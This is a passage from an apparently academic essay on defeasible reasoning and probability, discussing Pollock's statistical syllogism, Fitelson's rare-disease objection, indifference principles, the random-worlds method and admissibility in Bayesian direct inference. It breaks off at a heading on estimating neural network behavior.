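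Doerpmund applies the same reasoning to a lottery with a million tickets in which every hundredth draw has no winner. The probability that some ticket will win is 0.99, and each ticket is even more likely to lose than in an ordinary lottery. Suppose the agent accepts that every ticket except the last will lose. Two possibilities remain: the last ticket will win, which had a probability of 0.00000099, or no ticket will win, which had a probability of 0.01. The probability of a winner is now about one in ten thousand, which undercuts her reason to believe that there will be one. Without that belief, she can accept that each of the million tickets will lose without contradiction. She therefore believes that no ticket will win, although 99 draws in 100 have a winner.

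According to Doerpmund, Pollock thought that collective defeat applies exactly when the claims are negatively relevant, meaning that accepting some of them makes the others less likely. The claims in this lottery are negatively relevant, because the probability that the last ticket will lose falls from above 0.999999 to about 0.9999 if all the others lose. Subproperty defeat then rules out the higher figure as a reason, but the lower one is still easily high enough for the statistical syllogism. Negative relevance therefore doesn't lead to collective defeat here.

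The weakest step seems to be the agent's acceptance that 999,999 tickets will all lose. Each of these claims is nearly certain, but their conjunction has a probability of only about 0.01, and Doerpmund himself doubts that anyone should accept it. Pollock can't easily reject it, though. He treats a conjunction as being as well supported as its weakest member, so this one counts as better supported than the claim that some ticket will win, which has a probability of only 0.99. If he refused to use improbable conjunctions as defeaters, he would lose his solution to the preface paradox, because the 999 claims that the book's author relies on have a probability of only about 0.37 of all being true.

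Doerpmund concludes that the theory can never warrant a claim whose probability is below 1. He splits the claim into N equally likely parts and has the agent accept that all but one of them are false. If N is large enough, the probability of the original claim then falls below 1/2. (His formula has 1/N where it should have the claim's probability divided by N, but this affects only how large N must be.) For a claim with a probability of 0.9, ten parts are enough. The bag example has ninety parts, one for each red ball, and if 89 of the red balls stayed in the bag, the probability that the ball taken out was red is 1/11. Like Korb's argument, this one works only for claims that have natural parts, because the syllogism has to support the denial of each part. Projectibility therefore matters to the argument, although Doerpmund says it doesn't matter to his discussion.

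Korb splits both the probable claim and its negation, whereas Doerpmund splits only the probable claim, and this changes what Pollock's agent believes. When both are split, as with ten numbered white balls in the bag, the arguments about single balls block one another and she has no belief about the color. In a case where only the probable claim is split, a machine releases one of ninety numbered red balls nine times in ten, and otherwise releases the only white ball. The probability of staying inside is 0.99 for each red ball and 0.9 for the white ball. The agent therefore has stronger reasons for the ninety claims that a particular red ball stayed inside, so those claims survive, and she believes that the machine released the white ball.

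The probability of red is 0.9 in both versions. If Levi's inquirer asks what color the ball is, with a boldness of 0.5, she believes both times that it is red, since the 0.1 probability that it isn't is below her cutoff of 0.25. Kyburg's agent believes the same if her threshold is 0.9. She also believes of each red ball that it stayed behind, but doesn't combine these beliefs to conclude that they all did. Pollock could reach the same verdict by refusing to accept improbable conjunctions, but he would then have to give up the free use of deduction that he defended against Kyburg.

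## Fitelson's objection and the measurement of support

Pollock valued free deduction partly because he thought Bayesians could not account for it. He made this charge in his last book, *Thinking about Acting* (2006), where he also complained that Bayesians expect people to know too much logic. His target was the view that a belief is justified to the degree that it is probable. In 2010 Branden Fitelson, a philosopher who works on theories of evidence, answered both charges and then raised a problem for the statistical syllogism.

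### Theorems nobody has proved

As Pollock reads it, the probability calculus gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. If probability measured justification, everyone would be fully justified in believing theorems that nobody has proved, and nobody could be justified in believing anything inconsistent. Yet, as Pollock points out in *Epistemology and Probability*, mathematicians once believed that every property determines a set, and presumably they were justified. The principle turned out to entail a contradiction, so on this reading its probability was always 0.

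Fitelson replies that the calculus requires certainty only about the tautologies of whatever simple language it is applied to, such as "it is raining or it is not". If the language treats a whole mathematical claim as a single sentence with no internal structure, the calculus allows any probability for it. Daniel Garber used this freedom in a 1983 model that treats "these axioms entail this theorem" as an unstructured sentence, which a person may be unsure of. The modeler then stipulates that, given the axioms and the entailment, the theorem has probability 1. A student who is certain of the axioms and gives the entailment a probability of 0.6 must give the theorem at least 0.6, and once she has checked a proof she must give it 1. In the same way, the mathematicians could give their principle about sets a high probability until they learned what it entailed.

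Garber wanted to explain how a long-known fact can support a new theory. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. The anomaly already had a probability of 1, so conditionalizing on it could not raise the probability of anything. On Garber's approach, the discovery that general relativity entails the anomaly supported the theory.

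Garber's student must still recognize every tautology of her language, and some are too long for anyone to see through. Fitelson concedes this. But Pollock himself held that tautologies are always warranted, whether or not anyone has worked them out. His complaint therefore has little force against a Bayesian who offers probabilities as degrees of warrant. Pollock's own singular probabilities also give every logical truth a value of 1, though he never claimed that they measure justification. (Fitelson notices too that Pollock's axioms omit the ban on negative probabilities, so a claim could have probability 2 and its denial −1. The slip is easy to mend.)

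### Small doubts that add up

Pollock's other charge concerns deduction from several premises. People constantly combine their beliefs and draw conclusions without calculating anything, and they expect those conclusions to be justified too. Pollock argued that a Bayesian could endorse this habit only if a valid argument's conclusion were always at least as probable as its least probable premise. No form of argument that needs more than one premise meets that condition. Even a conjunction can be less probable than either claim in it, as with the infection and the penicillin allergy.

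Fitelson answers with a theorem from the logician Ernest Adams. A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty is never more than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one of several things happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities.

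Suppose a nurse assigns a probability of 0.99 to "this child has measles" and 0.99 to "if he has measles, he is contagious". The two uncertainties add up to 0.02, so "he is contagious" has a probability of at least 0.98. (If the probability of the conditional is the probability that he is contagious given that he has measles, as many philosophers think, the minimum is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801.) A Bayesian could then call beliefs justified if their probability is at least 0.98 and highly justified if it is at least 0.99. The nurse can reason from highly justified premises to a justified conclusion without doing any arithmetic. Fitelson thinks this shows that Pollock exaggerated, though he does not hold that justification works this way.

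The reply works for short arguments. A conclusion at 0.98 is no longer highly justified, so the nurse can't use it as a premise as freely. With a hundred premises at 0.99, the uncertainties add up to 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees the conclusion any positive probability. Fitelson admits the strategy has limits. Pollock would say people reason from a hundred premises all the time.

### A positive test for a rare disease

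Fitelson doubts that Bayesians should equate justification with probability, and the example he uses to explain why also raises a problem for Pollock. Jim is a 35-year-old American man. One in 10,000 such men has a certain disease. A test for it errs one time in 1,000, both among men who have the disease and among men who don't. Jim tests positive. The expected numbers in a population of ten million 35-year-old American men are as follows.

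| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 999 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Do not have it | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,998 | 9,989,002 | 10,000,000 |

Jim's positive test lowers the probability that he is free of the disease from 0.9999 to about 0.91, since 9,999 of the 10,998 men who test positive are free of it.

Jim has tested positive, and 91 percent of men like him who test positive do not have the disease. The statistical syllogism therefore makes his positive result quite a strong defeasible reason to believe that he doesn't have it. The reason would be even stronger for a rarer disease. If only one man in a million had it, 99.9 percent of those who tested positive would be free of it. Fitelson finds this hard to accept, since a positive result from a reliable test ought to count in favor of having the disease.

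Fitelson explains the oddity with a distinction from Carnap. Evidence can leave a claim with a high probability (firmness), or it can raise the claim's probability (increase in firmness). The two usually occur together, but not in Jim's case. After the positive result, Jim is still very probably healthy, but this is less probable than before, and the probability that he has the disease has been multiplied by about 900. According to Fitelson, many Bayesians hold that evidence is a reason to believe a claim only if it does not lower the claim's probability. On that condition, Jim's result is not a reason to believe he is healthy.

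Pollock could object that these are ordinary frequencies and not the nomic probabilities his rule requires. Fitelson has a variant that answers this. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people who have had syphilis, and in few of them. By the syllogism, a diagnosis of early syphilis would be a strong reason to believe that the patient will never develop paresis. If Pollock instead denied that "free of the disease" is projectible, he would lose the everyday inference that a man who has not been tested is healthy.

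A better reply uses subproperty defeat. Before the test, Jim's doctor had a reason based on the population rate of 0.9999. The lower rate for men who test positive, 0.91, undercuts that reason and gives her a weaker one. The positive test therefore makes her belief less secure, as it should.

This explains the loss of support. It also fits what a sensible doctor might say. She might tell Jim that even among men with his result most turn out to be fine, but she would not say that he is probably fine *because* he tested positive. In the syllogism, the positive result and the statistic form a single reason, and nothing shows that the result is evidence against the conclusion. Pollock could insist that by a reason he means only something on which a person may properly base a belief. His theory would then also need a notion of evidence favoring a claim, which doctors need too when they decide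 which test to order.

### Strengths that subtract

Pollock could have defined such a notion. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock 2001) measures the strength of every defeasible reason by comparing it with an instance of the statistical syllogism. A reason that would exactly counterbalance a syllogism with probability r has strength log(r/(1 − r)). With logarithms to base 10, a probability of 0.5 gives a strength of 0, 0.91 gives about 1, 0.99 gives about 2 and 0.9999 gives about 4.

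He arrived at this scale by way of biased lotteries. In his earlier work an opposing argument either defeated a conclusion or had no effect on it. He came to think that a weaker opposing argument can reduce a conclusion's support without defeating it, and that one should subtract its strength. Suppose ticket 1 in a ten-ticket lottery has one chance in a million and each of the others has about one in nine. The reason to believe that ticket 1 will lose has a strength of 6. The argument that it will win, because all the others will lose, is only as strong as the reason to think that any one of the others will lose, which is about 0.9. The difference is 5.1, and we may believe that ticket 1 will lose. In a much larger lottery, where each of the other tickets has 11 chances in a million, the opposing argument has a strength of nearly 5. What remains is about 1, the strength that goes with a probability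 of 0.9167, and Pollock judges that too weak to justify the belief. (He gives this lottery 10,000 tickets, but the chances add up to 1 only if there are about 91,000.)

A Bayesian will find the second verdict strange, because ticket 1 has the same one chance in a million in both lotteries. But it helps with Jim's case. His 0.91 falls just below 0.9167, so by the same standard his doctor is not permitted to believe that he is healthy. The positive result still gives her a reason, but not one good enough for belief. Fitelson can restore the problem by making the disease rarer, since the reason has a strength of 3 if one person in a million has the disease. Most people would then agree that Jim's doctor may believe him healthy, but would still deny that the test result is why.

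Since r/(1 − r) is the odds, Pollock is measuring strength by the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale Bayes's theorem becomes addition. The new strength is the old strength plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A positive result is 999 times as probable if Jim has the disease as it is if he doesn't. The logarithm of 999 is about 3, so the support for his being healthy drops from 4 to about 1. A claim with a high probability is therefore high on Pollock's scale, and evidence that raises a claim's probability moves it up the scale. Pollock could have said that evidence favors a claim when the best undefeated reason for the claim is stronger with the evidence than without it. That would answer Fitelson by adopting the Bayesian distinction between high and raised probability.

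### Twenty premises and one conclusion

In deductive arguments, degrees of support on Pollock's scale can differ from probabilities, because he rates a conclusion as highly as its weakest premise. If twenty independent premises each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Yet by Pollock's rule, their conjunction has as much support as each premise alone.

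Pollock defends the rule with the example of an engineer who deduces the right size for a bridge girder from a hundred independent measurements. If each measurement has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the probability that all are correct is only 0.37. If support behaved like probability, she could never be justified in relying on all the measurements together, but engineers do so without hesitation.

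Engineers do rely on calculations that combine many measurements, but these calculations seldom require every measurement to be right. Suppose an engineer adds up the lengths of a hundred segments. Her errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, and each measurement has a 0.99 probability of being within a millimeter of the truth. The total then has a 0.99 probability of being within ten millimeters, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. If the design tolerates an error of ten millimeters, she can trust the total, even though at least one measurement is probably off by more than a millimeter. Probability theory explains her confidence here. Where a result does depend on every part, engineers multiply the parts' probabilities. A chain of twenty links, each with an independent 0.95 probability of bearing a load, has a 0.36 probability of bearing it, so the chain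 is less reliable than its weakest link.

Pollock also had an argument that does not depend on examples. When a conclusion follows deductively from warranted premises, we can argue for it by joining the arguments for those premises and adding the deduction. Deductive steps have no defeaters, so anything that defeated the combined argument would have to defeat the argument for one of the premises, and by assumption nothing does. Pollock infers that the conclusion is warranted too, and he calls Kyburg's denial of this an "epistemological absurdity". The argument is sound if a belief can lose its warrant only through a defeater for a particular step. A Bayesian will reject that assumption, because the risk of error in each of the twenty premises can be too small to count against believing it, while the total risk undermines the conclusion without any single step being at fault.

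Pollock's treatment of testimony suggests that he should have had some sympathy with this. If two people report that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, Pollock denies that their reports together must give more support than either does alone, though it seems that they must. The joint support depends on how often a report is true when two people make it, and in a community where people back each other up only when they are lying, the second report lowers the support. He therefore looks for a statistic about the combination instead of computing the joint support from the separate strengths. The same caution ought to apply to a conjunction. If the support that two reports give to one claim depends on how the reports are related, the support for twenty claims taken together should depend on how the claims are related, and the minimum of their strengths doesn't reflect that.

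The rule is at least easy to apply. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* (2010) requires an agent to be able to compute degrees of justification from readily observable features of its arguments, and quickly enough to keep up with the arguments as it constructs them. Finding a minimum is quick, but adding uncertainties, as Adams's theorem allows, is hardly slower. Twenty premises at 0.95 have a total uncertainty of 1, which would give an agent that added uncertainties a good reason to stop and ask whether the premises are independent, a reason it would not have if it used Pollock's rule.

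### Defeaters in terms of probability

Jim's case suggests that probabilities can represent much of how reasons defeat one another, though Pollock might answer that they cannot, even if they handle conjunctions well. Suppose Jim's doctor learns that the laboratory swapped his sample with a stranger's. The positive result is then irrelevant to Jim, and the probability that he is healthy returns to 0.9999. Suppose instead that the sample was his, but an independent repeat of the test is negative. With these error rates the two results cancel exactly, so the probability again returns to 0.9999.

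The swap undercuts the inference from the positive result to the disease, whereas the negative result rebuts it, yet both change the probability by the same amount. A Bayesian can distinguish the two by asking whether the positive result still matters once the doctor has the new information. It doesn't matter after the swap, but it matters a great deal after the negative repeat, because a negative result alone would have put Jim's chance of having the disease at about one in ten million instead of one in ten thousand. Bayesians have recently tried to account for the whole distinction in similar ways. Their critics reply that some defeaters are of neither type and that probabilities alone can't distinguish these from the other two types.

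Probabilities do better than Pollock's strengths when the doctor is unsure of the facts. Suppose that one percent of the laboratory's result sheets carry the wrong patient's name. The probability that Jim is healthy is then 0.99 × 0.91 + 0.01 × 0.9999, which is still about 0.91. In Pollock's theory, the doctor starts with a reason of strength 4 from the population rate. The claim that Jim tested positive undercuts this reason, but her support for that claim has a strength of only 2, because 99 percent of the sheets are correct. Under Pollock's earlier all-or-nothing rule, a defeater weaker than its target has no effect, so she would reason as if there had been no test. Under his 2001 rule, she subtracts 2 from 4, leaving a strength of 2. That corresponds to a one percent chance that Jim has the disease, but the correct figure is about nine percent.

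Pollock noticed a similar difficulty in direct inference. An insurer may be surer that Helen is a woman than that she is a reckless driver, and so have better support for putting her chance of an accident at 0.03, the rate among women, than at 0.1, the rate among reckless women. Pollock solved this by letting two weak defeaters act together. The information that Helen is reckless undercuts the inference to 0.03, and the conflicting conclusion of 0.1 then defeats the support that remains. This solution doesn't work for the belief that Jim is healthy, because both statistics support that belief, so no conflicting conclusion can serve as the second defeater.

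The Bayesian doctor gets the better answer because she knows how often sheets carry the wrong name and what each possibility implies about Jim. If many different things could go wrong in the laboratory, she would lack some of the probabilities she needs, which is the problem that led Pollock to his defaults.

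## Whether defeasible defaults hide a prior probability

When a doctor lacks some of the probabilities she needs, a Bayesian tells her to supply them as priors, and Pollock tells her to use a default until she learns better. A Bayesian may object that Pollock's default functions as a prior probability, since it is a rule about what to expect when we know nothing more. If it is a prior, Pollock has to justify which possibilities he counts and how he weights them. He can't answer the objection just by saying that the rule is defeasible, because Bayesians also change their probabilities when they learn something. Pollock's late work is the best place to test the objection because he derives his defaults there from explicit counts.

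### Combining two statistics

In the 1990 theory, Bernard's two positive tests supported conflicting probabilities that defeated each other. Pollock later found a rule for combining such figures. Suppose that the proportion of Fs is *a* in a whole population, *r* among its members that are G, and *s* among those that are H. If we know nothing else, we should expect the proportion of Fs among things that are both G and H to be

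rs(1 − a) / [a(1 − r − s) + rs].

Pollock says he needed six months to find and prove this rule, though a program he wrote afterwards could prove it in seconds. The formula is Bayes's theorem with an assumption of independence. This is easiest to see with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial. Among people with Bernard's symptoms, the odds of having the disease are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The first positive test raises the odds to 0.7/0.3, multiplying them by 14/9. The second test alone would raise them to 0.75/0.25, multiplying them by 2. If the two tests are independent both among people who have the disease and among people who don't, Bayes's theorem lets us apply both multipliers. The odds become 1.5 × 14/9 × 2, or 14/3, and the probability is 14/17, about 0.82.

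With letters in place of numbers, the final odds are r/(1 − r) times s/(1 − s) times (1 − a)/a. Turning these odds back into a probability gives rs(1 − a) divided by rs(1 − a) + a(1 − r)(1 − s), and multiplying out the second expression gives Pollock's denominator. (Pollock prints 0.875 for Bernard, but his formula yields that figure only if the base rate is 0.5 instead of 0.6.)

Pollock adds to Bayes's theorem an argument that we may expect the two tests to be independent, both among people who have the disease and among people who don't. In the group with the disease, a certain number of people test positive on each test. Nearly all the ways to pick two subgroups of those sizes make them overlap by about as much as independence predicts. The same holds for the group without the disease. A Bayesian will say that counting this way amounts to adopting a prior that gives every arrangement of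 test results equal weight. That prior gives almost no weight to arrangements in which one medicine triggers both tests in healthy patients, whereas a doctor who has seen tests fail together would give them more.

The formula's result depends heavily on the base rate. In another of Pollock's examples, a disease has a base rate of 0.1, and each of two positive tests alone raises its probability to 0.4. Together they raise it to 0.8. If we assumed a base rate of 0.5 because we didn't know the real one, the formula would give about 0.3, so a second positive test would make the disease less likely. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern pointed out to Pollock that using 0.5 here is equivalent to Arthur Dempster's well-known rule for combining evidence, and Pollock counts the result against that rule.

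Pollock's own rule for an unknown base rate is more subtle, because learning the two figures of 0.4 changes the base rate one should expect, but it has a milder form of the same fault. He does not work out this case, but solving his equations for it gives an expected base rate of about 0.43 and a combined probability of about 0.37, still below 0.4. The doctor knows that a positive test is supposed to be a sign of the disease, but the count leaves this out unless she adds it.

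### One half, one third or two thirds

The simplest of the late defaults is Pollock's indifference principle, by which we should expect a generic probability to be 0.5 if we know nothing about it. The reason is again that most subsets of a large set contain about half its members.

Suppose botanists have just discovered a species of orchid. By the principle, we should expect half of these orchids to be red. We should also expect half to be white and half to be yellow. If we then learn that every orchid of the species has exactly one of these colors, the three expectations can't all be right, because the proportions add up to 1.5. Pollock's method can handle this because there are now three ways to classify each orchid. Nearly all the ways of classifying a large number of orchids put about a third in each group, so the expected proportion of red ones falls to 1/3. This expectation defeats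 the earlier one because it uses more information.

But the answer depends on which properties we happen to mention. Someone who divides the orchids only into red and not red expects 1/2 to be red. Someone who also divides the non-red ones into white and yellow expects 1/3. If she instead divides the red ones into crimson and other reds, and leaves the rest undivided, she should expect 2/3, because two of her three groups are red. None of these people has seen an orchid of this species. Restricting the properties to projectible ones doesn't obviously help, since crimson and yellow seem as fit for ordinary generalization as red. The complaint against principles of indifference is old, but *Probable Probabilities* does not discuss cases like these. The figures here come from applying its method of counting to them.

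A Bayesian also has to choose how to divide up the possibilities. But she presents her choice as a judgment that others may dispute, whereas Pollock says his inferences avoid "ad hoc postulates" because they come from theorems. The theorems are sound, but using them to form expectations treats the properties people ask about as if someone had picked them at random from all the subsets.

### A hundred red orchids

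A worse consequence of equal weights is that the colors of observed orchids don't affect the probability that the next one is red. Suppose there are three orchids, each of which may be red or not, so there are eight possibilities. If the first two turn out to be red, two possibilities remain, one in which the third is red and one in which it isn't. With equal weights, the probability that the third is red is 1/2, the same as before the first two were observed. Even after a hundred red orchids, the probability that the next one is red would still be 1/2.

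Other weights do allow learning. We could treat each number of red orchids (none, one, two or three) as equally likely, and divide its probability of 1/4 equally among the arrangements with that number. "All three red" then has probability 1/4, and "only the first two red" has 1/12. After two red orchids, the probability that the third is red is 3/4. Under the same scheme, after a hundred red orchids, the probability that the next is red is 101/102. Rudolf Carnap discussed both kinds of weighting in 1950. He rejected equal weights for complete descriptions of the world because under them experience could never affect expectations.

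The objection can be extended to Pollock's main default, though this extension is not in *Probable Probabilities*. By Pollock's theorem, the accident rate among young Maryland drivers with girlfriends called Martha has probability 1 of being as close as we like to the general rate, 0.07. Suppose a survey of 1,000 of these drivers finds that 300 had accidents. A Bayesian who used the theorem as her prior would still be certain that the rate is close to 0.07, because conditionalizing on a possible survey result can't lower a probability of 1. She would have to attribute the 300 accidents to an extraordinary coincidence.

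Pollock does not use it as a prior. The paper's closest thing to a reply is that Pollock, unlike Carnap, thinks we learn the proportions by statistical induction and not from logic alone. The 1990 book gives induction its own basis, deriving it from the statistical syllogism and the mathematics of nomic probability. Once the survey gives us a reason to think the rate is about 0.3, we should stop expecting 0.07.

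This reply shows that Pollock's agent can learn, but it needs a rule that gives the survey priority, and the defeaters he lists in the paper don't include an observed sample. Comparing the strengths of the arguments doesn't provide that rule. On his 2001 scale, a reason based on a probability of 1 is infinitely strong. The argument for 0.07 is weaker than that only because it also relies on the statistic for all young drivers. The argument for expecting half the orchids to be red relies on no statistic, so no sample could outweigh it on that scale.

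Induction relies on most large samples resembling their population, and the default relies on most subsets resembling it. Suppose we count both at once, over every combination of a possible narrower group and a possible sample from it. Even among the combinations where 30 percent of the sample had accidents, nearly all have a rate of about 7 percent outside the sample. Pollock therefore has to count subsets before the survey and samples after it, and neither count determines when he should switch.

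The default can survive without the theorem. A Bayesian may also start with an expectation of 0.07 for the drivers with girlfriends called Martha, but spread her probability over a range of rates around it. If she is about as confident as someone who has already seen 100 such drivers, 7 of whom had accidents, the survey will move her estimate to 307/1,100, or about 0.28. She and Pollock agree before the survey. Her prior also settles how quickly she should change her mind, which the single figure of 0.07 does not. That is the part of a prior that Pollock's default leaves out, and he has to get it from his theory of induction. (Levi, who preferred indeterminate probabilities where an agent has no grounds for a definite one, would ask both of them where the 0.07 came from.)

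### Counting possible worlds

Some computer scientists accept the charge and make the prior explicit. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) describe the random-worlds method. It starts from a knowledge base, a list of everything an agent knows. The list may include statistics, facts about individuals, strict laws and rules such as "birds typically fly", which they read as "almost all birds fly".

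To find the probability of a claim, we suppose that the world contains some finite number of things, N. A possible world specifies which of the N things have which properties and relations, and which things the names in the agent's vocabulary refer to. We give every possible world the same prior probability. We then discard the worlds in which something in the knowledge base is false, and the probability of the claim is the fraction of the remaining worlds in which it is true. Since we rarely know how many things there are, we let N grow and take the value that the fraction approaches. The statistics need only hold approximately, because otherwise "80 percent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis" would imply that the number of such patients is a multiple of five.

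In the main example of Bacchus and colleagues, the agent knows that 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis and that Eric has jaundice. The method gives a probability of 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis. If there are only five jaundiced patients and four have hepatitis, there are five ways to choose the one without it and five patients who might be Eric, which makes 25 equally likely combinations. Eric has hepatitis in 20 of them. If the agent also knows that Eric is tall, the probability stays at 0.8, because in nearly all large worlds hepatitis is about as common among tall jaundiced patients as among the others. If the agent has a different statistic for a narrower class that includes Eric, the method uses that one. It therefore reproduces Reichenbach's advice in simple cases without any rule about reference classes.

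Bacchus and colleagues think such rules were a mistake. Kyburg and Pollock rule out disjunctive classes, which join unlike groups with an "or", in order to exclude artificial narrow classes such as Eric and all jaundiced patients without hepatitis. But some disjunctive classes are useful. In another example from the paper, Tay-Sachs disease occurs only among babies of two populations, Jews of eastern European descent and French Canadians from a certain area, and 2 percent of babies in the combined population have it. If an agent had to ignore disjunctive classes and knew only the combined figure, she could not apply it to a baby from either population. Pollock could answer that the populations share a genetic history that makes their union projectible, but then he needs to know the genetics before he can use the statistic.

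A second complaint is that reference-class theories often give no useful answer when classes overlap. Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Fifteen percent of people with high cholesterol get heart disease, as do 9 percent of heavy smokers, but there is no figure for people in both groups. Bacchus and colleagues say that Kyburg's system puts Fred's probability of heart disease in the interval from 0 to 1, and that Pollock's 1990 theory is no more helpful. They think the answer should be some combination of the two figures.

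They don't give a number for Fred, but Pollock's equations for an unknown base rate put it at about 5 percent, lower than the rate for either high cholesterol or smoking. The two methods should agree when all the information is about proportions, because both count the ways of distributing properties over a large finite population. With no information about people in general, the count leads us to expect about 26 percent of them to get heart disease, so high cholesterol and smoking both look like protection against it. If the knowledge base includes a general rate of, say, 5 percent, the probability for Fred is about 25 percent. If it includes only the fact that heavy smokers get heart disease at least as often as people in general, the probability is 15 percent.

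Bacchus and colleagues could fairly reply that any doctor knows smoking is harmful, and that their method assumes the knowledge base contains everything the agent knows. But a doctor who leaves out something obvious then gets a precise and badly wrong answer, whereas with Kyburg's method she could at least have seen the uncertainty from the width of the interval.

The method handles one puzzle about acceptance well. In Poole's example, Tweety seemed to belong to no kind of bird, because every kind is exceptional in some respect. If "birds typically fly" means that almost all birds fly, then any kind that doesn't fly contains almost none of the birds, and the same is true of every other exceptional kind. But a fixed list of kinds that each contain almost none of the birds can't include all of them, so the knowledge base is inconsistent, and we have to correct it before asking about Tweety.

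Bacchus and colleagues defend equal weights only for finite collections of worlds, since the principle of indifference leads to paradoxes in infinite or continuous ones. They also say they have mostly set aside the question of learning, which they consider very important. This is a large omission, because the method gives equal weight to complete descriptions, as in the case of the three orchids. Even if a hundred named orchids are all red, the probability that the next one is red remains 1/2. An agent who uses the method therefore needs some other way to get her statistics, as Pollock's agent does.

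### Maria, John and the dice

An explicit prior does not remove every difficulty, because Bayesians also need a principle of direct inference. The best known is David Lewis's Principal Principle. If a person supposes that the chance of an outcome is 1/6, her degree of belief in it should be 1/6, provided that her other information is "admissible". Roughly, information is inadmissible if it bears on the outcome other than by bearing on its chance. Lewis's readers have usually taken such information to be rare, like something learned from a crystal ball.

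Wallmann and Hawthorne (2018), in *Admissibility Troubles for Bayesian Direct Inference Principles*, argue that it is common. Maria is watching a game of craps and knows that the next toss of two fair dice has a 1/6 chance of adding up to seven. John, whom she trusts, tells her that he will buy her dinner if, and only if, the toss comes up seven. It seems that she should still give a seven probability 1/6. But suppose she had thought dinner only 10 percent likely, whatever the dice did. Her probability for "seven and dinner" was then 1/6 × 0.1, and her probability for "no seven and no dinner" was 5/6 × 0.9. John's statement rules out the other two combinations. If she conditionalizes on it, her probability for a seven becomes 0.1/(0.1 + 4.5), or about 0.02. If she had thought dinner 90 percent likely, it would become about 0.64. It stays at 1/6 only if she had thought dinner exactly 50 percent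 likely.

She can't avoid the problem by always starting at 1/2, because John might have offered dinner at any of a dozen restaurants, and she can't think each of those dinners as likely as not. (In 2017 Hawthorne, Wallmann and two colleagues had argued that Lewis's principle implies a principle of indifference. Richard Pettigrew replied in 2018 that it does not.)

Weaker statements also cause problems. If John promises dinner if the dice show seven but says nothing about other results, and Maria had thought dinner 50 percent likely, her probability for a seven falls to 1/11. Wallmann and Hawthorne also prove that a statement changes the probability of an outcome exactly when its denial does, so long as neither is certain. "Neither a seven nor a dinner" rules out a seven and so changes its probability. Its denial, "a seven or a dinner or both", must therefore change that probability too,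 although it sounds harmless.

One way out is to say that John promised more than that the seven and the dinner go together, since he will wait for the dice and then act. Wallmann and Hawthorne show that if a seven is no better evidence of such a promise than any other result, learning of the promise leaves the probability of a seven at 1/6. Maria's probability for dinner then moves to 1/6 instead. Kyburg treated the coin and the chocolate ice cream in the same way.

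She can still learn the bare fact in other ways. Suppose the dice have already landed, and a friend who has seen both the dice and John's diary tells her only that either there was a seven and John has booked a table, or neither happened. If she had thought a booking unlikely, she now has good reason to think there was no seven, so the Bayesian answer of 0.02 looks right.

Other cases are harder to explain away. Wallmann and Hawthorne describe Chuck, a 50-year-old man whose medical profile gives him a known chance of developing Alzheimer's disease by 70. Maria overhears two technicians discussing his brain scan. She can't make out the result, but their tone makes her think the disease more likely. Bayesians often handle such vague evidence with Richard Jeffrey's rule, which lets a person shift her probabilities without becoming certain of anything new. After the shift, Maria's probability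 for the disease, given that the medical theory is true, no longer equals the chance that the theory gives. She has learned no statement that anyone could call inadmissible.

The same paper raises a difficulty about narrower classes. Suppose, with invented figures, that healthy men of 50 have a 0.3 chance of dying by 75, and that the chance is 0.5 for those who smoke and 0.25 for those who don't. If Maria uses all three figures for Chuck, then by the probability calculus she must think it 20 percent likely that he smokes, because 0.5 and 0.25 average out at 0.3 only with that weighting. But she may have smelled smoke on his coat and think it 90 percent likely. His probability of dying by 75 is then 0.475, and the general figure no longer applies to him, even though she doesn't know that he smokes.

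Wallmann and Hawthorne suggest that a Bayesian could drop the general figure whenever the theory contains a more specific one. Hawthorne finds this acceptable, but Wallmann thinks it implausible that the mere existence of a figure for smokers should stop anyone from using the general one. He concludes that Bayesian direct inference fails.

This disagreement doesn't help Pollock much, because the argument about Chuck uses only the probability calculus, which Pollock's singular probabilities obey by definition. If his agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to Chuck being a smoker and accepts the two specific figures, she must also arrive at 0.475. But subproperty defeat, as he states it, removes the general figure only once she is warranted in believing that Chuck belongs to the narrower class. He would need another defeater for when she only suspects it.

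### Probabilities of probabilities

These results may arise only because philosophers talk loosely about chance. In an ordinary probability model, an event is just a set of possible outcomes, and nothing marks one of these sets as the claim that the chance of a seven is 1/6. *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020) investigates this suspicion and shows that, in simple models, we should expect nearly any new information to change a conditional probability. Suppose five equally likely outcomes are compatible with what we know, and a claim is true in two of them. Learning that a further event occurred leaves the claim's probability at 2/5 only if the event includes all five outcomes, and only one event in 32 does.

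The paper then considers a richer kind of model, which Haim Gaifman proposed in 1988. Each possible world in it has its own expert probabilities, so "the chance of a seven is 1/6" picks out a definite set of worlds. In these models, information about chances can be harmless, as Lewis wanted. But the problem with John's dinner remains. If Maria's prior probability for dinner is *d* and she thinks the dice are irrelevant to it, her new probability for a seven is d/(5 − 4d), which equals 1/6 only when *d* is 1/2. The proof uses only the ordinary rules of probability, so adding more structure to the model cannot prevent the result.

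*Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* takes this as a reason to doubt that conditional probability correctly represents direct inference. Maria's opinion about the dice rests on a known chance, while her opinion about dinner is a guess about John, so she ought to revise the guess. That seems right about John's promise. However, the paper represents the promise as the bare claim that the seven and the dinner either both happen or both fail to happen, a reading that Wallmann and Hawthorne had already given Bayesians grounds to reject. On the richer reading, conditionalizing does revise the guess, because Maria already has an opinion about how likely John is to make and keep such a promise if the dice show seven, and how likely if they don't. She needs those probabilities before she hears from him, and the known behavior of dice doesn't supply them.

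## How defeasible estimates of neural network behavior are made

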